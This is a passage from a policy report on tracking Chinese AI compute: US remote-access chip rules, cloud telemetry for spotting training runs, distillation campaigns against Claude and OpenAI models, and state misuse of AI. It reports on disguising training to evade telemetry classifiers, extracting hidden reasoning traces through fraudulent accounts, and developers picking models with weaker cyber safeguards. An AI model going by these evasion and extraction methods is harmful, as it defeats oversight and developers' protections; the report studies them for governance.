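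Megaspeed's business was supplying computing power to Chinese companies, so the 86,000 chips Nvidia found at its sites matter at least as much here as the roughly 50,000 that were missing, which have received most of the attention. Epoch AI counted the missing chips as about 111,000 H100 equivalents. If the chips Nvidia found were of the same mix, they would equal about 190,000 H100s and could perform 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days at 35% of peak, five times the 2023 executive order's threshold for general models. Megaspeed may have divided them among many customers, so no single developer necessarily had close to that much computing power. Smuggling estimates leave out all the chips Nvidia found.

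CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes a smaller, earlier case in which iFlyTek, a Chinese speech recognition company on a US blacklist, rented access to A100s through third parties. iFlyTek could not have bought those chips legally.

Investment figures are less useful for identifying who rents chips. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), but American cloud companies are among the builders, and we can't tell who a data centre's customers are from what it cost to build.

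Singapore has also investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia. Garekar reports that Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI gave it little help despite repeated requests. One government may therefore not learn a customer's name even if another has found it.

### Renting was not exporting

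For most of this period, American law treated selling chips quite differently from renting them out. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the export rules, because nothing leaves the country when a customer sends a job to someone else's machine. It took the same position in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and concludes that, until November 2026, the controls did not bar a data centre from offering remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would need a licence.

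BIS first tried to get customers' names in January 2024, when it proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers by collecting each customer's name, address, payment method, contact details and login IP addresses. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same.

The second part of the proposal would have required cloud companies to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer arranged to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Each report would have included the customer's identity, an estimate of the run's total operations, and its expected start and finish dates. Shipment records, end-use checks and location checks don't provide nearly this much information about a training run. An official with such a report would not need the training-compute formula, because the cloud company would already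 have estimated the total operations, perhaps before the run ended.

BIS took comments on the proposal until the end of April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the training reports. The identity checks could have gone ahead because they rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, but no final rule appears to have followed. The proposal also had a large gap because it covered only American cloud companies and their resellers. An operator like Megaspeed, which ran its own chips, would have had nothing to report.

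In May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it also published guidance on rented chips. BIS warned that a seller might need a licence if it knew both that a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train models for a company headquartered in China and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Sellers seldom know how a model will be used before it is trained. A seller who knew only that the customer would be Alibaba could go ahead.

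Congress has meanwhile tried to change the law that these opinions interpret. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current Remote Access Security Act in 2025. He told the House that controls on physical exports leave China "a real tool to sidestep" them, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports. The bill would extend export control law to remote access, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* predicts that it would lead to stricter identity checks on cloud customers.

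The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republican and two Democratic senators backing the Senate version, including Tom Cotton, who also introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill had not become law when BIS acted on its own in November 2026.

### The rule of November 2026

The immediate pressure on BIS came from the Megaspeed scandal. On 12 November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, whom American officials suspect of spying for China. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Four days later BIS announced a rule that, by its own account, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. A specialist quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas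 data centres* (Stan, 2026) had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Information had already reported that Commerce was finalising a remote access rule, so the scandal probably affected the rule's timing and authorship more than whether it was issued.

The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires companies to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP) to customers from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran and Cuba. A customer counts if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these countries. BIS will review applications case by case.

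In American export law, "knowledge" of something includes awareness that it is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that sellers and data centres must carry out "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership. Garekar expects that every data centre in Singapore will have to audit its clients to make sure that none is a shell company or subsidiary with a Chinese parent.

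Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains in detail several other provisions that determine the rule's scope.

- It adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", meaning sites that a network joins so that they can share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. An operator can't stay below the threshold by putting 500 chips in each of ten connected buildings.
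- It covers later changes of use. Suppose an operator buys chips for Malaysian banks and a year later rents them to a Chinese developer. It needs a licence at that point, even though no chip has moved and even if it bought the chips second-hand. This is the sharpest break with the 2009 opinion, since it is the rental that triggers the requirement.
- It ignores the usual allowance for foreign-made goods with a small American component, so building a covered chip into a foreign server doesn't free the server from the rule.

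Data centres already supplying such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Only these existing suppliers get the extra time, although Garekar describes the 90 days as a delay before the whole rule begins.

The rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems could be hard to apply. Garekar gives TikTok's local operations as an example of what it covers. TikTok's Chinese founder, ByteDance, also develops large language models, and the same chips can do both jobs. An operator could be sure the exemption applied only if it knew what ByteDance was running on its rented cluster.

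BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and the rule also includes statements on whether earlier data centre deals with Chinese customers were legal. Morrison Foerster calls those statements significant but contestable, while Garekar writes that renting to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent was not illegal until BIS acted. The dispute affects what investigators can learn, because an operator who fears prosecution for an old contract will be less willing to describe it in a licence application.

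### What 12 million TPP amounts to

At 989.4 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, an H100 has a TPP of 15,830. The old Diffusion Rule provides a check, since it equated an allowance of 26.9 million TPP with about 1,700 H100s, or roughly 15,800 each. The threshold in chips is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

That is 95 eight-chip servers, drawing about one megawatt before cooling. It takes about 2,400 of the older A100s to reach the same line.

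Dividing 12 million by 16 bits also gives the combined speed directly, whatever the chips: 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. At 35% of peak for 90 days:

7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Epoch AI's usual range of 30–50% of peak gives 1.7 to 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A developer who did most of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers could perform about twice as many operations, at lower precision.

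OpenAI's GPT-3, finished in 2020, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, and Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4, released in 2023. In three months, a customer just below the line could therefore do a training run about six times the size of GPT-3's and a tenth the size of GPT-4's. Because algorithms have improved, the resulting model would be better than one trained with the same amount of compute in 2020 or 2023. At the same pace, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take twelve years. BIS has put the line well below what a leading general-purpose model needs, and it writes in its background note that it wants to control access at a level useful for training or running advanced models.

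The line is much too high to catch small specialised models. A customer with 758 H100s would reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the 2023 order's threshold for biological models, in about four and a half days. The rule measures how much computing power a customer can use at once, not for how long, so the same customer could keep its chips for a year and perform 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP without crossing the line.

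### What falls outside the rule

BIS's summary leaves open at least one important question, which is whether computing power rented to different Chinese customers is added together or counted separately. The rule's background section refers to a significant volume of computing power provided to "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters, while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If five unrelated Chinese customers each rented 500 H100s in one building, the combined total would be more than three times the threshold. The operator would need a licence if BIS adds the customers together, but not if it counts each one separately. Operators have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and the firm advises them to address the threshold and how computing power is added up towards it.

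A single customer could also rent from several operators whose sites aren't connected to each other. The table assumes H100s running at 35% of peak for 90 days.

| Arrangement | Total chips | Licence needed? | Largest single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 chips at one site | 700 | No | 1.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 700 chips at each of five linked sites | 3,500 | Yes | Up to 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
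| 700 chips at each of five unconnected sites | 3,500 | Apparently not | 1.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |

The linked-site provision matches the engineering fairly well, because a developer needs fast connections to combine sites in one large run, and those connections bring the sites within the rule. But much of a developer's work doesn't need fast connections. The developer can test small versions of a model at one site, generate training data at another and answer users' questions at a third. Splitting a big project is still a poor way to hide it, since a developer that wanted 20,000 H100s would need 27 separate sites below the threshold.

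Hidden ownership is probably a more serious weakness. The rule depends on where a customer or its parent company has its headquarters, and a new company in Singapore can look independent on paper if the real owner acts through a local director. An audit would catch a subsidiary that Alibaba openly owns, but it would be less likely to catch a company set up to look independent, such as the one prosecutors say a defendant used to order servers for Megaspeed. If a Chinese founder actually moves a company's headquarters to Singapore, and it has no Chinese parent, the company doesn't meet the rule's definition.

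The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't appear to cover chips that an American cloud company buys at home and rents to a Chinese customer from a data centre in, say, Virginia. The Institute for Security and Technology says the Remote Access Security Act would cover this kind of computing, which is one reason the bill still matters after the rule. The rule does cover American companies' overseas data centres. The exemption for American companies applies to the separate licence for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and Stan notes that the exemption requires monthly reports.

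### Whether a licence requirement produces more knowledge

An operator that applies for a licence has to tell BIS about its Chinese customers. BIS can then compare the application with Nvidia's sales, visit the site, and attach conditions such as regular reports. For learning what China is building, a granted licence is better than the old arrangement, in which the customers' names stayed in an operator's files in Johor.

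Refusing a licence may leave BIS worse informed. The customer could turn to Huawei chips in China, buy smuggled Nvidia ones, divide its work among small rentals, or come back under another company's name. BIS would know that the customer had wanted 20,000 chips but not what it used instead. Operators that expect refusals may not apply at all.

BIS hasn't said how many applications it expects to grant. It reviews them case by case, so it could approve some, but it wrote in the rule that the restrictions "will undermine the ability" of companies from China and the other listed countries to train advanced models with American chips. That suggests it plans to refuse large applications.

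Supporters can fairly answer that the aim is to limit what Chinese developers can do, not to gather information about them. A developer that loses 20,000 rented H100s and finds only 5,000 smuggled ones is harder to watch, but it can also do much less. The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get round the chip controls, and closing an easy path is worthwhile even if some find a harder one. BIS says it aims to bring the rules on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. The rules were inconsistent, since a blacklisted company like iFlyTek could rent the same chips it couldn't buy.

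Most published criticism concerns economic costs. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, from a Washington think tank that favours lighter regulation, accepts that the Remote Access Security Act would probably hold back rivals' military and AI development but expects it to slow American AI development too. Garekar warns that the November rule could end Southeast Asia's data centre boom and leave Singapore with two classes of operator, because American cloud companies are exempt from the licence requirement that local ones face. The United States might gain information if this pushes regional customers towards American companies, which American investigators can question more easily, but would lose it if customers turned to Chinese cloud companies running Chinese chips.

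The argument that strict rules drive customers out of sight is stronger for large customers than for small ones. BIS loses no information about small developers, because they were below the threshold and it had no record of them before. A developer with 20,000 rented chips can't easily replace them with small rentals, so it has to give up computing power, obtain chips illegally or lie about who it is. Lying requires false contracts and payments from somewhere, which American investigators have used to trace several smugglers. Buying Chinese chips requires neither and leaves foreign governments with nothing to trace. How much information is lost under the rule therefore depends largely on how many good chips China can make for itself.

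There is also less to lose than the argument implies. Before November 2026, an operator that rented chips to Alibaba had no general duty to tell the US government. BIS could investigate, but in the Megaspeed case officials took months to request even Nvidia's sales records. Records that arrive that late are of little use for tracking AI development.

Malaysia's response shows how quickly cutting off a company can replace monitoring it. On 24 November the country advised data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on American blacklists, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). If landlords follow the advice and end Megaspeed's leases, its servers will have to go elsewhere, perhaps to a new owner, and the chips will no longer be at the addresses Nvidia's inspectors visited.

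The February 2027 deadline for existing suppliers will give BIS its best chance to find out who rents chips to Chinese companies. Every operator above the threshold that wants to keep those customers has to apply, so the applications could provide something like a census. It will leave out operators whose Chinese customers have just moved elsewhere, because operators that drop those customers before the deadline won't need to apply.

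## Usage records held by cloud operators and model companies

The February 2027 licence deadline should bring BIS the names of many Chinese companies that rent large numbers of chips abroad. To learn how those companies use the chips, an investigator would need the cloud operators' billing and technical data. American model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic hold a different kind of record. They sell access to finished models over the internet, so they receive the text of their customers' requests.

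### What an operator sees without reading customer data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of how governments could use cloud operators' records to oversee AI. It drew on privacy policies and interviews with six commercial operators, large and small. Operators already collected most of the useful data, because they need it to send bills, fix faults and catch fraud. The number of chips billed is much harder for a customer to falsify than a name.

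A large training run and a large inference service leave different patterns in this data.

| What the operator records | Large training run | Inference service |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved | Thousands, joined by fast links | Often many small groups that work separately |
| Duration | Weeks or months, then a stop | Open-ended |
| Power draw | High and fairly constant | Rises and falls with the number of users |
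| Traffic between machines | Heavy, in regular patterns | Lighter, mostly within a small group |
| Traffic with the internet | Little while the run lasts | Constant small exchanges with users |
| Storage | A large dataset, plus big files saved at intervals | The finished model and little else |

In training, thousands of chips repeatedly process separate slices of the data, combine their results and update the same model, so they have to stay synchronized. Developers also save copies of the partly trained model in case a machine fails, which explains the big files. A chip that answers users' questions usually works with only a few others and is busy only when users are sending questions.

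No single signal is enough to identify a training run. The owner of a popular chatbot may reserve 10,000 chips for a year to serve its users, and a scientific simulation can keep its chips as busy as a training run. Heim and colleagues suggest that operators ask their largest customers to declare what they are doing, then check the answers against usage data.

### From a bill to a FLOP total

An operator knows the number of chips and their peak speed, which a shipment record might also show, and it knows how long the chips ran, to the hour or better. It can estimate the last input to the training-compute formula, the share of peak speed achieved, from the chips' activity, memory traffic or power draw. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting.

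Usage records make compute estimates much more accurate. When an outsider has only rough ranges for the number of chips, the time and the share of peak performance achieved, the highest estimate can be nearly six times the lowest. If a bill lists 20,000 H100s for 90 days, only the share of peak is unknown, and Epoch AI's usual range of 30–50% gives 4.6 to 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An operator that measured the share could calculate a single figure.

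Even the measured total is only an upper limit for any one model, because the customer may have used part of it for failed experiments, small test models or inference. Heim and colleagues also advise operators to record the speed of the work as well as the total. If a customer moves a half-trained model from one operator to another, each operator records only a modest total, but can still tell from the speed that the customer was working on a large scale.

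### Experiments on recognising training

To divide a total between training and other work, the operator has to classify each job. Researchers had reached 95% accuracy in sorting AI jobs by type, using a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would carry over to a commercial cloud, because in most such studies researchers had run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of machine. An error rate of 5% may also be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

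In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether chip readings can reveal AI training even when people try to hide it. Each second, they took nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, and they made 1,404 recordings on nine chip models. Their program distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy.

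The method works because training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. To answer a question, a model runs its calculation forwards once. To learn from text, it must also run a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training as other work and retraining the program to catch the disguises. New disguises often worked at first. In the first round, a program trained only on honest jobs caught as few as 6% of the runs that used one of them. After training on other disguises, its average accuracy on an unfamiliar one was 95.2%. The hardest runs to catch came from attackers who could study the program itself, and it caught between 43% and 87% of those. It did best on training spread over several chips, catching at least 99.6%.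 That is encouraging because large models need many chips, but the largest machine tested had eight, so applying the result to a cluster of 20,000 is an extrapolation.

When training is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. The program missed about 1% of training and raised a false alarm on about 3% of other work. Suppose an operator has 1,000 rented clusters, 20 of which are being used to train models. The program would flag all or nearly all of those 20, but it would also wrongly flag about 30 others. If the operator checked only its 40 largest clusters, and half of those were being used for training, it would expect less than one false alarm. That supports Heim and colleagues' advice to screen by size first.

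This assumes the readings haven't been falsified. A customer renting part of a machine normally can't change what the operator's software reports, but the machine's owner can. The program could therefore help an operator monitor its customers, but it wouldn't help a government that distrusts the operator unless the chips had tamper-proof hardware that signed the readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 instead of relying on the chip's own reports. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training was identifiable mostly because the chip's power draw dips briefly when it updates the model's weights.

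They also tried four ways of disguising training. The program caught three of them at least 99% of the time without earlier examples of the disguise being tested, but caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule that checks for the power dip raised this to at least 98%. They wrote the rule for that disguise, so a new one might evade it more often. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a developer with 20,000 chips would get the work of 6,100 to 14,400.

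The probe has to be attached to the hardware, and a regulator would probably need to monitor the site continuously. BIS has trouble getting its officials into Chinese buildings even for short visits, so the method is more realistic for a future treaty than for watching an unwilling rival. Rahman and Tajdari describe a more intrusive software method called WAVE, a 2026 system by Xu and colleagues. It identifies kinds of inference with 87–93% accuracy by reading detailed counters inside the chip, but makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long.

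*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being reliable as developers spend more compute on inference and as methods for adapting finished models improve. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Much of the compute goes into writing the answers, which is inference even though it is part of training.

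Even a perfect classifier could identify only that a job was training. Heim and colleagues conclude that an operator can't check what data a customer trained on, or which model it ran, without looking at the customer's code and data. A model for writing advertisements and a model for designing toxins could produce the same bill and the same power curve. The operator's records are the best outside evidence of the size and timing of a training run, but they provide almost no evidence of the model's intended use.

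### Why governments see so little of this

Operators have had no general duty to report how foreign customers use their chips, because BIS never finalized its 2024 proposal on training reports. Their contracts also discourage them from volunteering the information. Operators promise not to look at customers' content unless they must do so to keep the service running or comply with the law. Promises about metadata, such as hours used and power drawn, are looser. Operators already share some records with other companies for fraud prevention and even marketing, and they answer enforceable requests from governments. A government could therefore get a good deal of information if it knew which operator to ask and had authority over it, though a Malaysian operator, for example, is subject to Malaysian law.

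Privacy law mostly protects the customer's identity. Names and internet addresses can count as personal data under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, though the rules differ between countries. Chip temperature isn't personal data, but it is of little use to an investigator without the customer's name.

Technical arrangements also limit what the operator can see. In a bare-metal rental, the customer rents a whole physical machine and controls all the software on it. The operator can't take readings from inside the machine, but it still has billing, power and network data. Some chips, including the H100, also support confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted from the operator while the chip processes it. Heim and colleagues hope that customers could use this feature to prove particular facts about a training run to a regulator without revealing anything else.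 In 2024, nobody had yet made that work at commercial scale.

If a customer divides its work among several suppliers, each supplier has records of only part of that work. Combining the records would require competitors, often in different countries, to share them, and they have little commercial reason to do so.

The biggest gap is probably inside China. Heim and colleagues count Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent among the world's largest cloud operators. When one of these companies trains a model in its own data centre, it keeps the usage records itself, so no intermediary has any to hand over.

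### Learning from another company's model

A company that sells access to its model knows what a customer asked and what the model answered, but not what chips the customer owns. Some business customers have agreements under which the company keeps no copy of the exchanges, so it learns much less about those customers.

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, but many people there use it through resellers that open accounts elsewhere and pass requests along. Chinese AI developers are among these users, and several American companies accuse them of large-scale distillation. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model (the teacher), saves the replies, and trains a weaker model (the student) to give similar ones. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions. The American companies object to developers covertly distilling a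 competitor's model against the competitor's terms of service.

The most valuable thing to copy is the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. Anthropic and OpenAI normally give customers only a summary of it. In a November 2026 paper, OpenAI compared two versions of the same student model, one trained on full traces and the other on the summaries and answers that users can see. The first generally scored far higher on cybersecurity tests, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

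Distillation also makes a developer's chip supply a weaker guide to how good its models can be, because a student model benefits from its teacher's training run without repeating it. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, cites a Brookings Institution view that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers come close to leading American models with far less compute.

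### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Anthropic made its first large disclosure on 23 February 2026. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its reply.

In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators accusing Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. The letter described nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). It was the largest known distillation attack on the company, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

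By September the numbers were much bigger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five. The daily averages in the table are totals divided by the number of days, assuming that "May to July" means all three months.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
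| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals can mislead because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Alibaba's total is five times the figure in the June letter, but the two periods only partly overlap. The campaign may have grown after the letter, or Anthropic may have later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba. There are no totals for the other two developers, SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company to collect such transcripts.

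Anthropic can count requests to its own model, but not transcripts that people later share or sell. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that companies may find direct attacks fairly simple to stop, while the trade in third-party conversations remains hard to track.

OpenAI reported its own case on 30 September. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July and says the operators got the model to reproduce its hidden reasoning without breaking into any database. 新智元 reports that in November OpenAI said it was banning thousands of linked accounts a week, and tens of thousands in some weeks. These figures count accounts in coordinated networks, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's, which count exchanges. Anthropic mentions a report on adversarial distillation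 that Google published earlier in 2026, and US agencies list Google's Gemini models among the targets.

In a joint advisory published in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six developers of running such campaigns and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. One of the six, StepFun, isn't on Anthropic's list, so the agencies must have had another source as well. But the advisory contains at least one mistake. It says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, when neither model had been released.

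### How good the attributions are

Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to particular companies "with high confidence". It looks for irregular activity and for metadata that links accounts to the same reselling network, and tries to identify who is behind the whole network before banning individual accounts. Requests can also help with attribution. For example, an engineer who asks Claude to debug an internal training system may reveal their employer.

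Networks alone don't reliably identify which developer sent a request. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several developers use the same resellers. Assigning every request from those accounts to Alibaba would overcount Alibaba's requests.

Outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts. OpenAI linked part of its case to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also have a stake in the matter, since they compete with the firms they accuse and have both used the issue to argue for tighter export controls. A memo from a research centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai notes that Anthropic's February announcement stressed the case for restricting chip sales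 to China.

The accused firms have said little in public. Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper covered the June letter. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, who attributed the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and called distillation a widely used technique. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic named three months later. Martindale reports that the Chinese government has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

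Tian's defence does not address Anthropic's objection, which is to the fake accounts and stolen payment cards. Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate. The evidence that the campaigns took place seems strong, since two companies and three government agencies had similar findings. The exact totals and each developer's share are less certain.

### What the requests show about Chinese developers

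Usage records can show an American company parts of a Chinese rival's training methods that would not appear in shipment records or power readings. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its Qwen models, and also used Claude to develop practice environments for reinforcement learning and to research model designs. Zhipu had Claude grade its models' answers and filter training data, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs.

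None of this gives the size of a training run, and distillation would not stand out in a compute estimate. The US agencies describe billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) over millions of exchanges, which suggests roughly a thousand tokens per exchange. At 2,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens, a fiftieth of the 15 trillion that Meta used for the main training of Llama 3.1. Long coding sessions could make the total several times larger, but it would still be a small part of a large run.

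The requests are much better evidence of which abilities the developers wanted. Anthropic says they mainly sought coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and the ability to carry out long tasks with software tools. The agencies' lists are similar but include some more ordinary goals, such as legal questions and creative writing for DeepSeek and customer service dialogue for Alibaba. Paying customers ask for most of these. A developer might also send requests about a skill its own model already has, to check it, so heavy targeting of a skill doesn't always mean the model lacks it.

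Zhipu provides the clearest evidence of interest in a dangerous capability. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, its researchers turned public data on software flaws into hacking exercises. They first tried to collect solutions from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because its cyber safeguards got in the way. They then collected solutions from another American company's leading model. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose that model, and an older Claude to grade the results, expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

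These requests show what Zhipu wanted, but they don't measure how well GLM 5.3 can carry out attacks. Hacking exercises are also a normal way to train people and programs for defence. The absence of such requests from other developers isn't very reassuring. In Anthropic's own research, a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

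Anthropic also received information by accident. It says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests over ten days. They included surveillance footage that a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded to track one person through Chengdu. DeepSeek forwarded an employee's documents on the specifications and strategic aims of a Chinese technology company's main AI programme. Foreign intelligence services would value such material, but it came from the private data of people who had never chosen to use Claude. Researchers who tested Kimi, Moonshot's model, through the company's own service at that time may have been testing Claude.

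### Foreign state users

Anthropic and other model companies also look for spies, soldiers and weapons researchers among their users. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic detected using Claude for cyber espionage in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers many more cases, including a Russian operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic connects this operation to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The hackers used AI to rebuild their malware whenever security products detected it.

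A China-based researcher with links to the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to write roughly 16 programs for planning electronic warfare and attacks on air defences. Midway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. This is unusually direct evidence of military use that shipment records could not have supplied, but it mostly concerns an American model. The researcher also connected the software to another model on an internal network, and Anthropic's records can't show how well that model worked.

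Biology is harder to judge because the same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of use by people associated with institutions in adversary states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had dangerous uses. The company didn't name the countries or institutions, and it doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm. It argues that AI companies will have "threat-relevant visibility into real-world use" that governments lack. That seems right for now, but governments get this information only when a company notices something and decides to share it. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities where appropriate.

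Banning a user can also stop a company from seeing what that user is doing. In May 2026 Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible, which was to be carried out at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days and began sending sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic knows about the change because the operator used Claude to write much of the code, but it no longer receives those questions.

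## What published models and papers reveal

Foreign analysts get most of what they know about a model's design from published weights. Once a developer has published them, it can't stop anyone with a copy from studying them, whereas a company that sells access to its model can ban a user.

### What comes with an open-weights release

A model release usually includes the weights, a configuration file that describes how they fit together, a technical report and a licence. The weights and configuration are hard to fake, since the model won't run properly if they don't match. Readers have to take the developer's word for much of the technical report.

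Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows what a model's published weights add to its announcement. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced K3 as a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. K3 is a mixture of experts, a model that contains many sub-networks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. The compute needed to train such a model depends on its active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article written before the weights came out, listed the number of active parameters as undisclosed, along with the training data and methods.

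Ten days after K3 was announced, its configuration file was public. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a study of model design, reports from that file that K3 has 93 layers and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. It has 104 billion active parameters, less than 4% of its total.

People also check a release by running it. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes how engineers got a smaller DeepSeek model to work on four AMD accelerators. They list 284 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active, which matches DeepSeek's own figures. If DeepSeek had misstated the model's size, users like these would soon have noticed.

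Developers often share their methods freely. In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot explains why it trained the model on images from an early stage instead of adding them at the end. According to *Kimi K3*, by Diogenes / Oratis, Moonshot also published six engineering projects with K3. One is its system for running sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which a model practises tasks.

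Licences reveal less, because they can show how a developer hopes to make money but not how it trained the model. K3's weights have a more restrictive licence than the engineering code. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) says Alibaba wanted a share of the revenue that large commercial users earn from its next open model.

### From parameters and tokens to a FLOP total

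With the number of active parameters and the quantity of training text, an analyst can estimate a training run without knowing anything about the chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

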